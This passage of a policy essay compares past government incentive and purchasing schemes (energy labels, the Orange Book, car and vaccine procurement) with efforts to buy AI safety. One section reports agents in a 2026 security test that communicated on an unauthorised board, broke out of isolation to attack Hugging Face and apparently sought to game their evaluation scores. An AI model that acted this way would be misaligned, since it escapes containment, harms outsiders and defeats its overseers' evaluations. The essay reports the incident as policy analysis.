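Arbel is most interested in how American incentives affect companies abroad. He writes that Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for these incentives, without any treaty. He gives no figures, and other governments were raising their own efficiency standards, so the size of the American effect is uncertain. Incentives could plausibly influence foreign AI companies that want American customers in the same way, but they wouldn't influence a foreign developer that gives its model away, even if criminals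 in America used it.

Efficiency labels work partly because they appeal to buyers' self-interest. A refrigerator that uses 100 fewer kilowatt-hours a year, at 15 cents each, saves its owner $180 over 12 years, and the reduction in pollution benefits everyone else. An AI label would have similar appeal if it identified models that make fewer mistakes in a customer's accounts. If it certified only safeguards for other people, a tax credit would have to supply the whole incentive.

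An AI label based on developers' own claims would be easier to abuse than an energy label, because buyers can check a refrigerator's electricity use with a meter but cannot measure most AI risks. Even the Energy Star label needed policing. In 2010 congressional auditors submitted fake products and obtained approval for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The government had relied largely on manufacturers' claims, and afterwards it required independent testing.

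### Secure computers

In the 1970s, the American military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without leaking secrets between them. It first paid researchers to build such machines. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department switched later in the decade to evaluating commercial products. The department would publish criteria for vendors to meet, and it expected customers to buy from vendors that did. The criteria came out in August 1983 and were nicknamed the Orange Book for the color of their cover.

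The Orange Book ranked systems from D, the lowest class, to A1. At class C2, users decided who could read their files, and the system recorded what users did. From class B1 upwards, the computer attached security labels to information and stopped secret files from reaching people without clearance, whatever the users wanted. Class A1 also required a formal verification of the design. Officials expected vendors to start at C2, practise at B1 and then build the more secure systems the government wanted.

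By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its highly secure system that year because it thought the market was too small. IBM gave its B2 system to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it. Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before they were published, attributes the shortage mainly to weak demand from government and other customers. The systems could also be hard to use. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried the underlying security model in a military email system, the result was almost unusable.

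The government then asked for less. A 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors responded by submitting their ordinary products for evaluation. They completed 17 evaluations in 1994, more than in 1984 through 1989 combined. Most commercial operating systems now had a certificate, so buyers could hardly avoid complying. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway.

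Vendors also had to satisfy evaluators who interpreted the criteria as they went along. IBM expected its RACF security product to reach C2, but it got only C1 because it couldn't guarantee that new files would contain no data from deleted ones. Evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower classes, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers didn't use. When independent researchers began to expose flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, certified products did no better than uncertified ones. In 2014, the programme's American successor concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

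Computing had also changed during those years. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied to standalone computers, while agencies were connecting theirs to networks.

This history is the closest of the five to AI, and it matches the earlier calculations about purchase conditions. Vendors met the requirement that cost them little, but most ignored the one that would have changed how they built their products, because revenue from federal orders couldn't cover the cost.

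### Five points of comparison

The table compares AI with these products on five features that affect whether public money can buy safety. The entries are rough judgements based on the histories above.

| Product | Can a buyer measure safety first? | Does the product stay the same? | Who bears most of the harm? | Is safety a separate part? | Can one failure reach far beyond the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
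| Cars | Mostly, in crash tests | Yes | People in the car and others on the road | Often | No |
| Medicines | Mostly, in trials | Yes | Patients | No | Seldom |
| Vaccines | Mostly, in trials | Yes | People who receive them | No | Seldom |
| Appliances (energy use) | Yes, with a meter | Yes | Owners through their bills, the public through pollution | Partly | No |
| Secure computers | Only in part | No | The agency whose secrets leak | No | Sometimes |
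| Advanced AI | Only for some risks | No | Often outsiders | Only for some safeguards | Yes |

Car regulators could set numerical safety standards. A steering column passed if a dummy body striking it at 15 miles an hour met no more than 2,500 pounds of force. But when the safety agency proposed a stricter test in 1970, it dropped the proposal after manufacturers objected that the evidence didn't support the new figures and that nobody could accurately measure the area of impact in a moving collision.

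There is no agreed equivalent of a car crash test for the gravest AI risks. A buyer relying on experience alone would need about 1,500 independent trials without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.2%, the level that is best for society in the worked example. A million people using the same model don't provide a million independent trials, because they are all exposed to the same flaws. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that regulators built their existing tools around systems that make predictions, and that models which generate text or images differ in their training, outputs and supply chains. It recommends regulating uses and impact. An agency buying a model can follow that advice for its own intended uses, but not for everything other people may do with the model.

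An AI model can also change after it is approved, whereas a car leaves the factory with the steering column that the inspector approved. Developers update models after release, customers retrain them, and a new tool can give an old model new abilities. The 1964 law gave carmakers 15 months' notice of each change to the standards, and several generations of AI models would come out in that time. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by certifying how a developer tests each new version rather than certifying a single version. But they would then be judging paperwork and procedures, as the Orange Book evaluators increasingly did.

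Agencies had a direct interest in the safety of cars and computers, since federal employees rode in the cars that GSA bought and secure computers protected agencies' own secrets. Even then, agencies often chose a cheaper or more convenient product. With AI, a government has a reason to care about harm to outsiders that private customers lack, because it answers to the public. But an individual agency has less reason to care, because it pays the higher price from its own budget while the benefit goes to everyone. NHTSA solved this problem for airbags by paying the extra $1,050 itself.

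The payment was simple because an airbag is a separate part with its own price. Some AI safeguards are similar, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons or a lock on the servers that hold a model. But a model's tendency to deceive users isn't a separate part that a developer can remove.

Secure computers had the same difficulty. Mathematics could prove facts about a design, but secrets could still leak through covert channels, such as one program signaling to another by keeping the processor busy or leaving it idle. According to *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), eliminating these channels was infeasible in practice. Vendors couldn't add security as an extra because it depended on how every part of the system interacted.

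An AI failure can spread much further than the harm from a dangerous car, which usually hurts a few people at a time, and it can do so before anyone has bought the product. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in which Hugging Face had no part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation would score them.

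Nobody appears to have died or been injured, so the incident is better evidence of how far a failure can reach than of how much damage it can do. Existing rules may not count it as serious. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that, of the Act's four categories of serious incident, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply.

The incident undermines the comparison with crash tests in another way. Engineers can crash a car without endangering anyone outside the test site, but an AI system being tested for its ability to attack computers may attack real ones if the barriers around it fail. Purchase contracts that require such tests therefore have to cover the cost of containing them, or the tests will put outsiders at risk.

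### The case for a loose precedent

Arbel accepts that AI doesn't yet have its "three-point seat belt", but he sees this as a reason to pay people to look for one. His argument for incentives doesn't depend on AI closely resembling refrigerators. He asks whether the public would be better off with incentives than without them, and argues that they cost little, can win political support and don't rule out stricter laws later. Good practices that developers adopt for a reward could also become what courts expect of any careful company.

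Policymakers can also borrow useful details from old policies for AI without expecting the same results. Examples include the fixed notice period for carmakers, the safety agency that paid for airbags and the ten-year supply contracts for vaccines. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel similarly use historical precedents to help design a system of tax incentives.

Precedents are less reliable when advocates use them to predict success. Arbel's opening example is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. No government paid Volvo to do so, and Congress hadn't yet set safety conditions for federal car purchases. This suggests that a company can profit from a reputation for safety, which if anything weakens the case for public money. But Ford gained no competitive edge from offering seat belts in 1956, and Bunch and Kubacki found it hard to tell whether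 any carmaker had gained from promoting safety.

Arbel also proposes public honours for safe developers. One of his examples is the Baldrige Award for quality, which carries no cash prize. He cites an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs, but the institute that runs the award commissioned that estimate. His other example is a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages. Employers need a good safety record to join, so much of that difference may have existed before they joined.

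The Orange Book weakens the claim that incentives have little downside. Lipner concludes that its costs probably outweighed its benefits, partly because security researchers spent years working on features that customers never used. An AI certificate with the wrong requirements could also misdirect safety researchers, whose field is small. Arbel suggests updating the requirements every six or twelve months, which would help officials drop bad ones. But a developer can't plan a large safety project around a requirement that may disappear before the work is finished. The 1964 law avoided this problem by giving long notice.

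### Matching precedents to AI risks

Appliance regulation is the best guide to handling everyday AI errors, such as a model that invents legal cases or deletes a customer's files. Customers suffer much of the harm themselves, so they already want reliable products, and a trustworthy label would help them choose one. Officials would need to test the products independently and update the tests often.

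For theft of a model's parameters, the 1964 car standards are a better comparison. A buyer can list protections that good companies already use and require the others to adopt them. But thieves, unlike collisions, adapt, so the Orange Book also serves as a warning. An inspector who checks only documents may certify a company that any competent attacker could break into.

Vaccines are a reasonable model for products that protect potential victims of criminal misuse of AI, such as better defences for hospitals and power stations, because governments can specify these products and buy them in bulk. The comparison is a poor one for filters that make an AI system refuse criminals' requests. These can be tested and fitted like car parts, but a criminal can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

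The Orphan Drug Act is relevant to research that companies neglect because few customers will pay for the result, such as studies of how to detect deception in models. The Act shows that a tax credit can attract companies to neglected work if success still earns them some money. A similar credit is therefore more promising for safety methods that also make a product reliable than for methods that protect only the public.

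None of these products is a good comparison for the risk that a highly capable AI system will escape its developer's control. The airbag fleet shows how a government could learn from small failures in weaker systems. For the strongest systems, the closest comparison is the Orange Book, because officials had to define a property of a whole system before anyone knew how to build it, and the market for such systems turned out to be tiny.
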